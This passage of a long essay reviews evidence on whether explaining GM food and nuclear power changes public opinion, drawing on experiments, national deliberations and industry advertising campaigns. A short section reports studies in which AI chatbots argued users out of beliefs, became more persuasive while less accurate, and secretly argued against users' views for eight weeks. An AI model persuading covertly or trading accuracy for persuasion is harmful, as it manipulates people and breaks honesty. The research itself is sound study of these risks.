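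*No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) repeated this with 2,355 Americans and five political topics. People were 9 percentage points more likely to get the answer right when it suited their side, so loyalty did bias them. But skill with numbers helped just as much when the answer was unwelcome. Of the earlier attempts to repeat the result that Stagnaro and colleagues list, one succeeded, six failed and three had mixed results. The more recent *Motivated reasoning about climate change* could not settle whether skill with numbers made people's bias towards their own side worse.

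These failures cast doubt on the experiment but not on the 2012 survey. The survey's results may have arisen because people who follow science and politics closely are more aware of which opinion their side is supposed to hold, rather than because they are clever at deceiving themselves.

### What happens when people are taught

Survey researchers have sometimes drawn advice about campaigns directly from their data. Durant and Legge (2005) analysed European survey answers from 1999 and warned that teaching people the science of GM food might be less effective than its promoters hoped, and might even be counterproductive. They suggested stressing the government's ability and willingness to protect the public instead. They may be right, but they had no data on an actual campaign. Testing one requires a randomised experiment, because people who volunteer to take part are unusual. This problem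 was also a concern in Britain's GM Nation? debate in 2003.

The experiment in *Modifying attitudes about modified foods* (McPhetres, Rutjens and colleagues, 2019) is probably the best evidence for the deficit model on GM food. The paper first showed, with samples from the United States, Britain and the Netherlands, that knowledge of genetic modification predicted attitudes much better than general science knowledge did. In the experiment, which lasted five weeks, some of the 231 American undergraduates who took part learned the basic science of the technology through online lessons. Those students became more favourable to GM food, saw less risk in it and said they were more willing to eat it.

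The experiment was very different from handing out a leaflet. Students are used to sitting through lessons, these students had a reason to finish, and most had probably never joined a campaign against GM crops. The experiment shows that a sustained explanation can work on people who pay attention to it.

Shorter messages have to compete with what people already believe. McFadden and Lusk (2015), in *Cognitive biases in the assimilation of scientific information on global warming and genetically modified food*, started from a simple model of how a sensible person learns:

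new belief = w × old belief + (1 − w) × new information

Here *w* is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a person gives to their old belief. Suppose one reader thinks there is a 20% chance that GM food is safe, another thinks there is an 80% chance, and both read a scientific statement that implies a 90% chance. If *w* is 0.75 for both, the first moves to 37.5% and the second to 82.5%. The first reader still thinks GM food is probably unsafe, but the gap between the two has shrunk from 60 points to 45, so giving more weight to old beliefs slows the change in people's views but doesn't by itself move them further apart.

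McFadden and Lusk gave Americans scientific statements about GM food and global warming. People's prior beliefs strongly affected how they responded, and about 12% considered GM food less safe after reading that it was safe. Some of the 12% may have distrusted the statement, and others may have started worrying about a risk that had never occurred to them. This is a real drawback for a campaign meant to reassure people, though it applied to a small minority.

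The cognitive scientists Michael Ranney and Dav Clark argue that pessimism about teaching comes mostly from misreading surveys. In *Climate Change Conceptual Change* (2016), they point out that hardly any Americans can explain how greenhouse gases warm the Earth, so surveys that compare people with "high" and "low" knowledge are comparing people who nearly all don't know the mechanism. When Ranney and Clark taught it, in sessions of between 2 and 45 minutes, people across the political spectrum became more accepting of climate change, and their views did not polarize. That result is hard to reconcile with the strong form of Kahan's prediction, at least for a short lesson that doesn't mention politics.

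### Stating the consensus or giving the reasons

A quicker method than explaining the science is to tell people how many scientists agree. A *consensus message*, such as "97% of climate scientists have concluded that humans are causing global warming", takes seconds to read. Its supporters reason that most people underestimate how far experts agree, and that people who learn the true figure will adjust their own beliefs.

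The wording of a message can affect how much scientific agreement people think there is. *Simple Messages Help Set the Record Straight about Scientific Agreement* describes two experiments on Americans in which stating the level of agreement as a number raised people's estimates more than describing it without one. Asking people to guess the number before revealing it raised their estimates further.

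Persuading people to agree with scientists is much harder than teaching them what scientists think. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg, Schaap and colleagues, 2022) pooled 43 experiments on climate change, GM food and vaccination. On climate change, reading a consensus message once raised people's estimate of expert agreement by 0.55 of a standard deviation, but their own belief in the facts by only 0.12. The average reader would rank at about the 71st percentile of the control group for knowing what scientists think, but at about the 55th for agreeing with them. Results for GM food were similar, and the evidence on vaccination was too limited for a firm conclusion.

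Single experiments can make the effect look bigger. In *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, telling people that 97% of food scientists consider GM food safe was associated with a shift of about a third of a standard deviation in their own belief. But that figure is an indirect effect, the part of the change that a statistical model attributes to people's new estimate of the consensus. Unlike the pooled 0.12, it relies on the assumption that the new estimate changed the belief and not the reverse.

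In a Swedish experiment, Sleboda and Lagerkvist (2021) tested whether explaining a claim persuades people more than just stating it (*Tailored communication changes consumers’ attitudes and product preferences for genetically modified food*). They wrote five messages about a GM potato with the help of plant breeders. One version explained how the potato's properties made it healthier or less risky, and the other made the same claims without the explanation. People who feared gene technology read about lower risks, and everyone else read about greater benefits.

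A first survey recorded the attitudes of 3,243 people on a scale from 0 to 100. About 7 to 10 days later, 1,554 of them completed a second survey that contained the messages. These are the average changes in attitude between the two surveys.

| Group | Explanation | Bare claims |
|---|---|---|
| Less worried about gene technology | +5.4 | 0.0 |
| More worried about gene technology | +6.0 | +2.5 |

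The average score of a control group that read nothing fell by 3.9 points, for no obvious reason. This drop, the loss of half the sample and the size of the groups are reasons to be cautious about the exact figures. Among less worried people, the advantage of explaining is unlikely to be due to chance. Among more worried people, the 3.5-point difference between the two versions could easily be due to chance, although Sleboda and Lagerkvist found clearer differences in which potatoes these people preferred. As they acknowledge, several earlier experiments, including a four-country European one on trusted sources, found that information left attitudes to GM food unchanged or made them worse.

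Altay, Schwartz and colleagues (2022) made the most direct comparison, in *Scaling up interactive argumentation by providing counterarguments with a chatbot*. Some participants read only that scientists agree GM organisms are safe, while others could also read answers to the most common objections. The consensus statement alone made attitudes somewhat more favourable. Adding the answers made them much more favourable, with the biggest changes among people who had been most hostile. Fernbach's confident opponents may not seek out an explanation, but some of them respond to one that answers their objection.

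The consensus message still has one advantage, because many more people will read a sentence than a page of objections and replies. Every experiment here made sure that people saw the message, so none of them measured how many readers a longer explanation would lose in ordinary life.

### Arguing with a chatbot

The Altay experiment included a chatbot that let people pick the objections that interested them and gave prewritten replies. It worked no better than a list of the same arguments. Newer chatbots can reply to whatever a person says, and researchers have been testing whether that helps.

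Much of this work began with Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. A chatbot then argued against that evidence for three rounds, and belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average. In *Just the facts* (2025), the same group varied the chatbot's instructions to find out why belief fell. The effect disappeared when the chatbot had to persuade without facts or evidence.

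*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with 19 AI models. Adapting the argument to a person's background added less than a percentage point to the persuasive effect. Telling the model to pack its replies with information was one of the most effective instructions. A conversation also persuaded people more than a written message of about 200 words did.

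These results support the explanation view less than they seem to, because in the 2025 experiment the methods that made a model more persuasive also tended to make its claims less accurate. Bodmer's group had hoped to improve people's understanding, but a large number of specific-sounding facts can change someone's mind without doing that.

The arguments may also need people's full attention. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (November 2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot that secretly argued against their opinion on an economic policy whenever the subject arose. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. One conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade them moved it by 21 points. Much public campaigning is closer to the eight-week condition, because its messages reach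 people while they are busy with something else.

All of these chatbot experiments except Altay's dealt with politics or conspiracy theories. Opinions about GM food might be easier to change, since in the United States they are not tied to a political party, or harder, since disgust at tampering with food may not depend on any factual claim a chatbot could rebut.

### Whether the effects last and change what people do

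Most of the experiments on GM food measured people's opinions soon after they had read something. Studies on other subjects that checked again later found that some effects lasted. Costello and colleagues found that a drop in conspiracy belief had not faded after two months. In Hackenburg's 2025 experiment on political opinions, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained after one month. The difference might come from the subject, since someone who has dropped a conspiracy theory hears fewer daily reminders of it than someone who has changed their mind about a party's policy.

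The bigger gap is the lack of evidence about actual behaviour. McPhetres asked students whether they would eat GM food. Sleboda and Lagerkvist had people choose repeatedly between bags of potatoes with different prices and properties, but the participants didn't pay for or receive any potatoes.

A few experiments have given people's answers real consequences. *Effect of information about benefits of biotechnology on consumer acceptance of genetically modified food* (Lusk, House and colleagues, 2004) reports auctions in the United States, England and France. Participants named the smallest payment they would take to swap an ordinary biscuit for a GM one and eat it. Reading about benefits to health, the environment or poor countries lowered the payment they asked for, by amounts that depended on the place and the message. The auctions involved real money and real food, but only one biscuit,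 eaten in a room with a researcher.

The strongest evidence on behaviour comes from a consensus message about vaccines. Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues (2022), in *Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations*, surveyed 9,650 Czech doctors and found that 90% trusted the vaccines. The public's most common guess was 50%. The researchers told a random part of a sample of 2,101 people the true figure and followed them for nine months. Vaccination was about 4 percentage points higher among those who had seen it. The message came from a source people already consulted about their health, and it changed what some of them did without explaining how vaccines work. It probably helped that the vaccine was free and nearby, and that people only had to decide once or twice.

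AI chatbots were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations, according to *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026). However, giving to a cause during or after an appeal is a single act, unlike buying food, which is a habit.

### A study that could settle the question

The missing experiment would combine McPhetres's lessons with a record of what people buy. Researchers would recruit shoppers through a supermarket that tracks purchases with loyalty cards and sells clearly labelled GM and non-GM versions of the same foods at the same price. They would first measure the shoppers' values, knowledge and confidence, then assign them randomly to three groups. One group would take a short course on how genetic modification works, including how it could do harm and how likely that is. Another would see only a consensus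 message. The third would take a course of the same length on an unrelated subject. The researchers would count the purchases of everyone assigned to a course, including those who gave up after the first lesson.

An experiment to test whether a course on GM food changes what people buy would have to be large. If 30% of the control group bought the GM version and the course raised that to 33%, the researchers would need roughly 3,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each group would be about 16 times the size of McPhetres's whole experiment. The researchers would also have to record purchases for a year.

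The result could then distinguish between views that surveys cannot separate. If the course group bought more GM food than the other two groups, and went on doing so, that would be the best evidence yet for the explanation view. If people with opposed values disagreed more after the course than they did in the control group, Kahan's prediction would have passed a proper test. If the course group passed the quiz and told the researchers they no longer minded GM food, but kept buying what they had always bought, the result would fit the view of those who advocate better rules and defaults.

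A study of nuclear power would have to measure political behaviour instead of purchases. Researchers could assign the course to some towns near a proposed site and not to others, then compare attendance at hearings, signatures on petitions and votes in a local referendum. An honest course might increase opposition, and the researchers would have to commit in advance to reporting this as an effect of explaining the technology, even if the sponsor had hoped for a different result.

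## When governments tried to inform a whole country: nuclear power and GM crops

Several governments have tried to explain a technology to a whole country before deciding what to do with it. Sweden, Austria and the Netherlands did this for nuclear power between 1974 and 1984, and Britain did it for GM crops in 2003. South Korea and Japan later asked a few hundred citizens to study nuclear power on everyone else's behalf. Most of these programmes involved *deliberation*, an organised process in which ordinary people study an issue, hear several sides and discuss it before giving a view. No government has tested the effect of a course on nuclear power by giving it to some towns and withholding it from others.

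If explaining a technology wins support for it, these national campaigns should have won support, because their organisers had far more time and money than someone writing a leaflet. Some sponsors clearly hoped they would.

### Sweden's study circles and referendum

In 1970 and 1971 every party in the Swedish parliament supported a plan to build 11 reactors, and the public took little notice. The Centre Party, which had a rural base, came out against the plan in 1973, and the oil crisis that autumn put energy on the front pages. The Social Democratic government paused the programme. In 1974 it paid Sweden's adult-education associations, many of them linked to parties, unions or churches, to run study circles on energy, in which groups of about ten people met for several weeks to read and talk about the subject. Some 80,000 people joined about 8,000 circles, and the circles reported more uncertainty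 than agreement. Parliament passed an energy act in 1975. *Saving Swedish Energy Policy* (Lofstedt, 1992) reports that the act raised the planned number of reactors from 11 to 13 and put more emphasis on saving energy.

National opinion was moving in the opposite direction. This table is calculated from two comparable polls reported in Holmberg and Hedberg's *Energy Opinion Compared Across Time and Space* (2013).

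| View on expanding nuclear power | December 1973 | January 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| For | 35% | 21% |
| Against | 22% | 44% |
| No opinion | 43% | 35% |

The study circles can't have caused much of this. They reached about 1% of Swedes, so the national figures would hardly have changed even if every member had turned against nuclear power. The political scientist Sören Holmberg attributes most of it to the parties. In the 1974 polls, Social Democratic and Centre Party supporters held very similar views. After all the parties took clear positions in the spring of 1975, the two groups moved apart, each towards its own party's line.

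The referendum five years later was a much larger exercise. A reactor accident at Three Mile Island in the United States in March 1979 pushed the Social Democrats into accepting a vote, and the other pro-nuclear parties followed. The historian Arne Kaijser describes the campaign in *Pathways into and out of Nuclear Power in Western Europe* (Kirchhof, 2020). Voters had three options, none of which would keep nuclear power permanently. One was to close the six working reactors within ten years. The other two, nearly identical, were to finish and run twelve reactors and phase them out later. They appeared separately because the Social Democrats didn't want to share a ballot paper with the Conservatives. Each side received 18 million kronor to make its case.

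Several hundred thousand people campaigned for early closure. Many joined study circles, which, unlike the state-funded ones of 1974, usually used a textbook called *Vote No*, with a print run of 170,000. In March 1980 the two slower options together won 58.0% of the vote, and early closure won 38.7%. Time's *A key vote on energy policy heartens pronuke forces in Europe* reported that the prime minister, Thorbjörn Fälldin of the Centre Party, told viewers he still opposed nuclear power but would carry out the result. Parliament set 2010 as the date for closing the last reactor. Nuclear output then tripled by 1985, and ten reactors were still running in 2010.

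The campaign moved opinion for a while. The figures below show the percentage of each party's supporters who said they were for nuclear power, minus the percentage against.

| Supporters of | 1979 | 1980 | 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | +30 | +57 | +30 |
| Liberals | −2 | +24 | −12 |
| Social Democrats | +18 | +28 | +7 |
| Centre Party | −72 | −68 | −65 |
| All voters | −5 | +9 | −6 |

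Supporters of the three pro-nuclear parties became more favourable to nuclear power while their leaders were campaigning for it, and less favourable afterwards. Among people who changed their minds between the 1979 election and the referendum, about four in five moved to their own party's position. Most of the rise in support came in the autumn of 1979, before the formal campaign began. If people had changed their views because they had learned something about reactors, the change should have lasted longer than the parties' interest in the subject. They may have learned something and then forgotten it, but that would not be much better evidence that explaining a technology changes people's minds.

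The debate did little to change what Swedes cared about in an energy source. *The Swedish Public and Nuclear Energy* (Zetterberg, 1980) reports that in polling by the Swedish institute Sifo in 1977, 1979 and 1980, people ranked safety for the environment first, freedom from risk second and cheapness last. The only notable change in how they rated the different energy sources was that they came to think of nuclear power as somewhat cheaper, so the industry got one of its arguments across, but it concerned the quality people ranked last. An industry group and an anti-nuclear magazine each paid for part of Sifo's research on the referendum.

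Lofstedt is harsher, arguing that politicians put little effort into informing the public and paid little attention to its answers. In 1990 he questioned people in the town of Umeå and found that they knew very little about the greenhouse effect, even though a decade of argument about nuclear power should have taught them something about the alternatives. His evidence comes from one town and concerns a related subject, but it suggests that a national debate can be intense and still leave people knowing little about energy.

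### Austria's ten debates

The Austrian government faced growing protests against nuclear power as its reactor at Zwentendorf, on the Danube, neared completion. The Socialist chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, wanted to avoid the kind of confrontations that had taken place at reactor building sites in West Germany. His government therefore arranged public meetings in ten cities between October 1976 and the spring of 1977, where experts discussed topics such as accidents and the effects of nuclear power on society, then took questions. The panels included both supporters and opponents of nuclear power.

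Christian Forstner, in Kirchhof's volume, calls the campaign a failure. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna-based United Nations body that promotes civil nuclear power, described the Salzburg meeting as a "festival for professional demonstrators" who gave the critical scientists ovations. It estimated that opponents made up 90% of the 1,000 people at the Vienna meeting, where they elected their own chairman. The agency was not a neutral observer, but nobody seems to have thought the meetings went well. The campaign also gave scattered local groups a reason to cooperate, and in May 1976, soon after the government announced it, they formed a national organisation to stop Zwentendorf from opening.

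When the main parties couldn't agree on the Zwentendorf plant, Kreisky called a referendum. On 5 November 1978, 50.47% of voters voted against opening the plant. *The Austrian nuclear power referendum* (1980), a paper from the polling company GfK, says the result surprised the country's political world. A month later, parliament unanimously banned nuclear power stations.

The vote is a poor measure of how the ten meetings affected opinion. Turnout was 64.1%, compared with more than 91% in the parliamentary elections of the same decade, and Forstner blames the result partly on Socialist supporters who stayed at home. The opposition People's Party said it favoured nuclear power but objected to this plant on safety grounds, so a conservative could vote "no" without opposing the technology. Local history also mattered, and it probably made some voters hard to persuade with lectures on reactor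 safety. In Vorarlberg, the westernmost state, 84.4% voted against the plant. People there had marched against a planned Swiss reactor for years, and in 1964 some 20,000 of them had stopped ministers in Vienna from naming a lake steamer after a Socialist president.

Austrians later came to see rejecting nuclear power as part of being Austrian. *The rejection of nuclear energy in Austria* argues that parties and interest groups did more to create this consensus than the protest movement or the public. This resembles Holmberg's account of Sweden, although in Austria the parties ended up agreeing.

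Eighteen days after the vote, the IAEA invited 21 people from Austria and other European countries to discuss what had gone wrong. They recommended audiences of no more than 50, short talks and plenty of time for informal conversation. They also said speakers should mention the risks at the start, so that they didn't have to admit to "minor problems" later, and should stop comparing the risks of a reactor with those of an hour's skiing or half a bottle of wine. This is good advice for anyone explaining a technology. But the agency also drew up a "public acceptance programme", which suggests that it blamed the failure on technique, and it doesn't seem to have considered that people might have understood the case for Zwentendorf and rejected it.

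### Three thousand Dutch meetings

The Dutch government was in a similar position in 1980. Its plans for more reactors had led to large demonstrations, and the governing parties disagreed about them. It postponed the decision and appointed a politically balanced committee to run a national discussion of energy policy. Between 1981 and 1984 the committee collected information from all the main interests, passed it on to the public and held more than 3,000 local meetings.

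Mulder (2012), in *The dynamics of public opinion on nuclear power*, used 30 polls to trace how opinion changed. In 1975, about half the population had no view on new reactors. By 1980 only about 10% had none, and most of those who had made up their minds were against them. In mid-1981 a large majority opposed building more. Opposition then fell steadily, and by early 1986 opponents were no longer an absolute majority. Support rose a little, but the share of people who said they didn't know rose more.

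Mulder suggests that holding the discussion mattered more than its content. He tracked the themes in Dutch public television's coverage of nuclear power and found that from 1976 the dominant one was how the country should decide and what say citizens should have. The government addressed that concern by holding 3,000 meetings. People may have trusted the government more as a result, and become less hostile to reactors without learning anything new about them.

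This is an inference from timing, and other events could explain the change. NATO's plan to station nuclear missiles in the Netherlands gave the same activists a more urgent cause, and the two largest demonstrations in Dutch history, in 1981 and 1983, were about missiles. Unemployment was rising fast, but Mulder points out that unemployment did not go with support for reactors in other periods, and that expensive oil had previously coincided with more opposition. He compares the Netherlands with its neighbours and the United States. West German opinion became slightly friendlier over those years, while American approval fell from about 50% to 35%. These countries serve as a rough control group, but they differed in too many ways for the comparison to be strong evidence. Opposition was also already falling in 1981, when the discussion had barely begun.

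The committee concluded in 1984 that too few people wanted new nuclear power stations to justify building them. Officials played this down, and early in 1986 the government asked parliament to approve new ones anyway. This was likely to damage any trust the discussion had earned, but its effect can't be separated from that of the Chernobyl accident in April, which turned the public against new reactors for nearly two decades.

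### GM Nation?

Britain held a public debate called *GM Nation?* in the summer of 2003, five years after an advertising campaign by Monsanto, the American GM seed company. The government had to decide whether to let farmers grow GM crops commercially, and it commissioned the debate alongside a scientific review and an economic review. It allowed about £500,000 and a couple of months for the debate. The Open University's *Achieving public dialogue* describes the process in detail. Ordinary people chose the questions in workshops. Six regional events then led to between 400 and 700 local meetings, with booklets and a video that most groups ignored. People returned about 37,000 feedback forms, and just over half of those who took part in the open debate never wanted to see GM crops grown in Britain.

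The organisers knew that people who came to the open meetings might not be typical, so they also recruited ten groups of people with no previous involvement in the subject. Each group met twice, two weeks apart, and the members looked into the issue in between. They arrived without firm positions. By the second meeting they were more convinced of some benefits, especially new medicines, but also more worried about the risks, and almost completely uncertain about the long-term effect on health. They wanted to delay the growing of GM crops, whereas many people at the open meetings wanted a ban.

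As people in these groups learned more, they saw both more benefits and more risks. Supporters of the deficit model would expect them to see larger benefits and smaller risks. The groups were small and there was no control group, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

The official report used the groups to argue that the people at the open meetings were not an unrepresentative minority. The psychologists Scott Campbell and Ellen Townsend objected in a letter to *Nature* that the evidence didn't support this. Self-selection can greatly exaggerate opposition. In a hypothetical population where 36% oppose something and opponents are ten times as likely as everyone else to send in a form, 85% of the forms would come from opponents, whether 370 or 37,000 were collected.

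A survey just after the debate gave a better picture of the whole country. For *GM Food*, MORI interviewed 1,363 people at home and found 36% against GM food, 13% in favour and 39% neither. An independent evaluation by Horlick-Jones and colleagues, cited by the Open University, concluded that the debate had probably overstated outright opposition. Times Higher Education reported that the researchers also thought the debate had lacked time, money and expertise.

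The less famous part of the survey is the comparison with earlier polls that asked the same question.

| View of GM food | February 2003 | June 2003 | July–September 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 14% | 14% | 13% |
| Neither | 25% | 33% | 39% |
| Oppose | 56% | 46% | 36% |
| Don't know or no answer | 5% | 7% | 11% |

Opposition fell by 20 points in about six months, but support did not rise. This is weak evidence that the debate made the country more thoughtful. Half of the fall had happened by late June, when the public meetings had been running for only about three weeks. Fewer than one Briton in a thousand filled in the forms, so any wider effect would have had to come through the news. The questionnaire also changed. In February and June the question was part of a regular poll on the environment, but later interviewers asked it after several others about risk and GM food, which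 may have made people more hesitant.

MORI also found little sign that the public felt better informed. In July 2002, 18% of people agreed that they knew a lot about GM food, and after the debate 19% did. The share who said they were concerned about it rose from 37% to 51%, although the 2002 question called the food "genetically engineered" and only 296 people answered it. People can worry more about a technology while becoming less sure that it should be banned, so this rise does not necessarily show greater opposition.

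In March 2004 ministers approved one type of GM maize, with conditions. Its manufacturer, Bayer, withdrew it within weeks. Participants in GM Nation? had never been told how their views would affect the decision, and some suspected the government had already decided.

### Two panels on nuclear power

Small panels avoid some of these problems. Organisers can pick members at random, give them good material and ask everyone the same questions at each stage. But a panel informs only its members, and the rest of the country has to take an interest in what they decide.

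Moon Jae-in became president of South Korea in 2017 after promising to cancel two reactors, Shin-Gori 5 and 6. Builders had already completed more than a quarter of the work, so he handed the choice to the public. A committee surveyed about 20,000 people by telephone and chose 500 to match the population in age, sex and opinion. For a month they read a booklet written with both sides and watched online lectures, and then spent a three-day weekend together in October. In all, 471 people finished. The committee reported these results:

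| Stage | Finish the reactors | Cancel them | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone survey | 36.6% | 27.6% | 35.8% |
| First meeting | 44.7% | 30.7% | 24.6% |
| Start of the final weekend | 57.2% | 39.4% | 3.3% |
| End of the final weekend | 59.5% | 40.5% | – |

The 23-point rise in support for finishing the reactors came mostly from undecided people making up their minds, although supporters of nuclear power often cite it as proof that people come round once they know the facts. Among those who gave a view, 57% wanted to finish the reactors in the first survey, and between 59% and 60% did at each later stage. The undecided split in much the same proportions as everybody else, and the final question had no undecided option. Some individuals may have changed sides and cancelled each other out, but the balance between the two camps hardly moved.

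On the broader question of the country's future use of nuclear power, 53.2% of the panel wanted less, 35.5% wanted the same amount and 9.7% wanted more. The government resumed construction and kept its policy of reducing nuclear power over time.

Japan held its panel in August 2012, 17 months after the Fukushima accident. The government was considering three shares for nuclear power in the 2030 electricity supply: none, 15%, or 20 to 25%. Of nearly 7,000 people surveyed by telephone, 285 came to Tokyo for a weekend of small-group discussion and questions to experts with differing views. The proportion of these participants who favoured no nuclear power rose from 32.6% before the weekend to 41.1% on arrival, after they had received a booklet, and to 46.7% by the end. Support for the highest share stayed at 13% throughout.

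Here, support for abandoning nuclear power still rises, from 52% to 62%, if we exclude people who had no single preference. But the panel was small, and the increase over the weekend itself amounts to about 16 people.

The government also invited written comments from the public that summer. Of about 89,000 comments, nearly nine in ten demanded an end to nuclear power. That was a far larger share than on the panel, as Campbell and Townsend might have predicted. In September ministers announced that they aimed to do without nuclear power in the 2030s, but the full cabinet did not adopt the plan. The opposition won the election in December and dropped the goal.

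### Why people moved in different directions

The South Korean and Japanese panels reached different results partly because they were asked different questions. The Koreans had to decide whether to abandon two half-built reactors on which the country had already spent a great deal, while the Japanese were choosing an energy supply for 18 years ahead. When the Koreans considered the long term, most of them, like the Japanese, wanted less nuclear power, so the two panels agreed more than their headline results suggest.

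Money already spent can't be the whole answer, because Zwentendorf was practically finished and Austrians still voted against it. The British groups suggest another possibility. Suppose a person's view of a technology works roughly like this:

view = (weight on benefits × size of benefits) − (weight on risks × size of risks)

Suppose that an honest explanation makes both the benefits and the risks look 2 points larger on a 10-point scale. Someone who gives benefits a weight of 0.6 and risks a weight of 0.4 becomes more favourable by 0.4. Someone whose weights are 0.3 and 0.7 becomes less favourable by 0.8. Both understood the explanation, and neither is irrational. These figures are invented, but the Sifo polls show that real publics also weight benefits and risks unevenly, and that Swedes cared far more about safety than about price. People who have recently watched a reactor building explode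 on television, as the Japanese had, probably weight safety even more heavily.

If this is right, whether an explanation helps its sponsor depends on what the audience already values. A government has good reason to run a panel if it wants to know what people think after learning more, but running one to win approval is risky, and explaining more clearly won't make approval more likely.

None of these programmes had a control group, so explanation may have had little to do with the changes, which may instead reflect the news, the political parties or the experience of being consulted. Outside events had the least time to interfere in Tokyo, where the programme lasted only a weekend, but members there may still have been responding to the people around them. The Swedish, Dutch and British programmes ran for months during political arguments, and their effects can't be separated from everything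 else that was happening.

Governments' later decisions are a poor guide as well. Dorothy Nelkin, a sociologist of science, compared several countries in Resources' *The nuclear power controversy in western Europe* and argued that the Netherlands and Austria could give up nuclear power because they had no reactor industry to protect. France had one, and although protest was as widespread there as elsewhere, protesters could not work through the courts, parties or local government, and construction went ahead on schedule.

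### Votes and household habits

All of these programmes measured votes or opinions, which required very little of the individual. There is some evidence from Sweden of what people did at home. The option that won the most votes in 1980 included a ban on electric heating in houses, and that year's energy act was also meant to discourage such heating. The new reactors then came into use and produced a surplus of electricity, so the state power company cut its prices in 1983 to find customers, and the other producers followed.

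About half of the extra electricity went into heating houses, according to Kaijser. Lofstedt found that household electricity use kept rising by 5% a year in the 1980s. Heating oil was expensive, and electric heaters were cheap to buy and install. Many Swedes responded to these prices, even though they had just been through the most intense public argument about energy in their history.

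## Does the speaker matter more than the message? Industry advertising in Nevada and Britain

Governments that held national debates on nuclear power or GM crops could say they wanted to hear the public's answer, but audiences know that a company advertising the safety of its own product has already chosen one. The nuclear industry in Nevada and the seed company Monsanto in Britain both ran such campaigns in the 1990s, and both failed publicly. People usually conclude that facts from a distrusted speaker don't persuade, so the speaker has to gain trust first. In 1999 researchers tested this by giving shoppers the same leaflets with different names on them.

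### Selling a nuclear waste site to Nevada

In 1987 Congress left Yucca Mountain, a ridge about 100 miles north of Las Vegas, as the only candidate for a national store for used reactor fuel. *Perceived Risk, Trust, and the Politics of Nuclear Waste*, by Slovic, Flynn and Layman, reports a survey of Nevadans from autumn 1989 in which 69.4% said they would vote against the site and 14.4% said they would vote for it. The researchers also asked 3,334 people, in Nevada and elsewhere, what came to mind when they thought of an underground store for nuclear waste. Of the 10,000 answers, 539 were "dangerous" and 37 were "safe".

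In January 1991 the American Nuclear Energy Council, an industry group, began funding a campaign called the Nevada Initiative. *Nevada Bets against Nuclear Waste* (Stauber and Rampton, 1995), a hostile account, quotes from the plan, which was full of military language. Television advertisements would provide "air cover". The organisers would hire local reporters to put the industry's side to other journalists. Kent Oram, a consultant who also advised the state's governor, trained government scientists to answer critics as a "scientific truth response team". Once people were less worried about safety, the campaign would move on to the merits of nuclear energy.

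Ron Vitto, a popular former sportscaster, presented the advertisements, which began in October 1991. In one, a train rammed a truck carrying a waste container, to show that the container would survive. In others, scientists from the Department of Energy, which ran the project, explained that nuclear waste would not explode.

Three weeks later the industry's own pollsters found that 72.4% of Nevadans had seen the advertisements, far more than the 40% average for the American health campaigns that Rice and Atkin describe. But fewer than 15% of those viewers said the advertisements had made them more supportive of the site, and 32% said they had become less supportive. Almost half said they didn't believe what they had seen.

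These answers made the campaign famous for backfiring, but they are weak evidence that it did, for the reason Graham and Coppock gave. About three-quarters of Nevadans already opposed the site, and many were probably just restating their opposition. The trend in opposition is better evidence.

| Date of survey | Against the site |
|---|---|
| Autumn 1989 | 69% |
| March 1991, before the advertisements | 80% |
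| November 1991, three weeks into the advertisements | 74% |
| Reported in May 1994 | 69% |

The lower opposition after the advertisements does not show that they worked either, because different organisations ran these surveys, and opposition had risen by 11 points in the 17 months or so before March 1991 without any advertising. The industry's pollsters reported that opposition in November was almost exactly what it had been before the advertisements. The campaign probably changed very few votes in either direction. WISE News Communique (1994) again claimed proof that the advertisements had backfired, citing the 1994 poll commissioned by Nevada's nuclear waste office, in which almost 30% of people said the advertisements had made them less supportive and only 10% said more. But opposition in that poll was back at its 1989 level.

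The campaign's reputation did suffer. Ed Davis, the council's vice-president, had told a state commission on television that the advertisements were meant strictly to inform and educate the public. Then an executive at a nuclear utility leaked the plan and a confidential letter asking power companies to help pay for it. State officials attacked the campaign for weeks. Two Las Vegas disc jockeys mocked it with "Ron Ditto", a sportscaster who was giving up his respect in return for money, and a restaurant advertised its tomatoes by pretending to hit one with a train. The council gave up the campaign. In a university survey in June 1992, almost 41% of people said the advertisements had lowered their trust in the project, and 3.3% said they had raised it. Those figures have the same weakness as the industry's poll, but the leak probably did some damage.

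*The Nevada initiative* (Flynn, Slovic and Mertz, 1993) gives three reasons for the failure. The managers misunderstood what the argument was about, the public found out about a covert attempt to manipulate it, and, most importantly, people didn't trust the industry enough to believe it about risk. The attempt leaked a few weeks after the disappointing November poll, so the leak can't explain that result. The misunderstanding is easier to demonstrate, because a film of an unbreakable container does not answer a complaint about fairness. In 1989, 73.6% of Nevadans wanted the state to keep fighting the site even if that meant turning down federal benefits, and 76% of people nationwide thought a state that produced no such waste should not have to store it.

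Distrust is a plausible explanation. *Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada* (Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues, 1990) surveyed 1,001 residents and, like Slovic's work in Nevada, linked opposition to distrust of the Department of Energy. It also linked opposition to worry about future generations. But people who hate the idea of a waste site may come to distrust whoever wants to build it, and a survey taken at one time can't show whether distrust caused the opposition or resulted from it.

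### Monsanto's million pounds

In 1996 American farmers began to grow a soya bean that Monsanto had modified to survive the company's weedkiller, Roundup. Processors mixed these beans with ordinary ones and shipped them to Europe without a label. Arthur (1998) points out in *Focus* that about 60% of processed food contained soya, so British shoppers could hardly avoid the new beans or tell when they were eating them.

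Monsanto hired a London advertising agency the following year. According to Marketing Week's *Monsanto tackles a sceptical public*, the company knew that reassuring people could alert them to dangers they had never thought about, and it considered talking only to groups such as doctors, teachers and journalists. It went ahead with advertising in June 1998, at a cost of £1 million.

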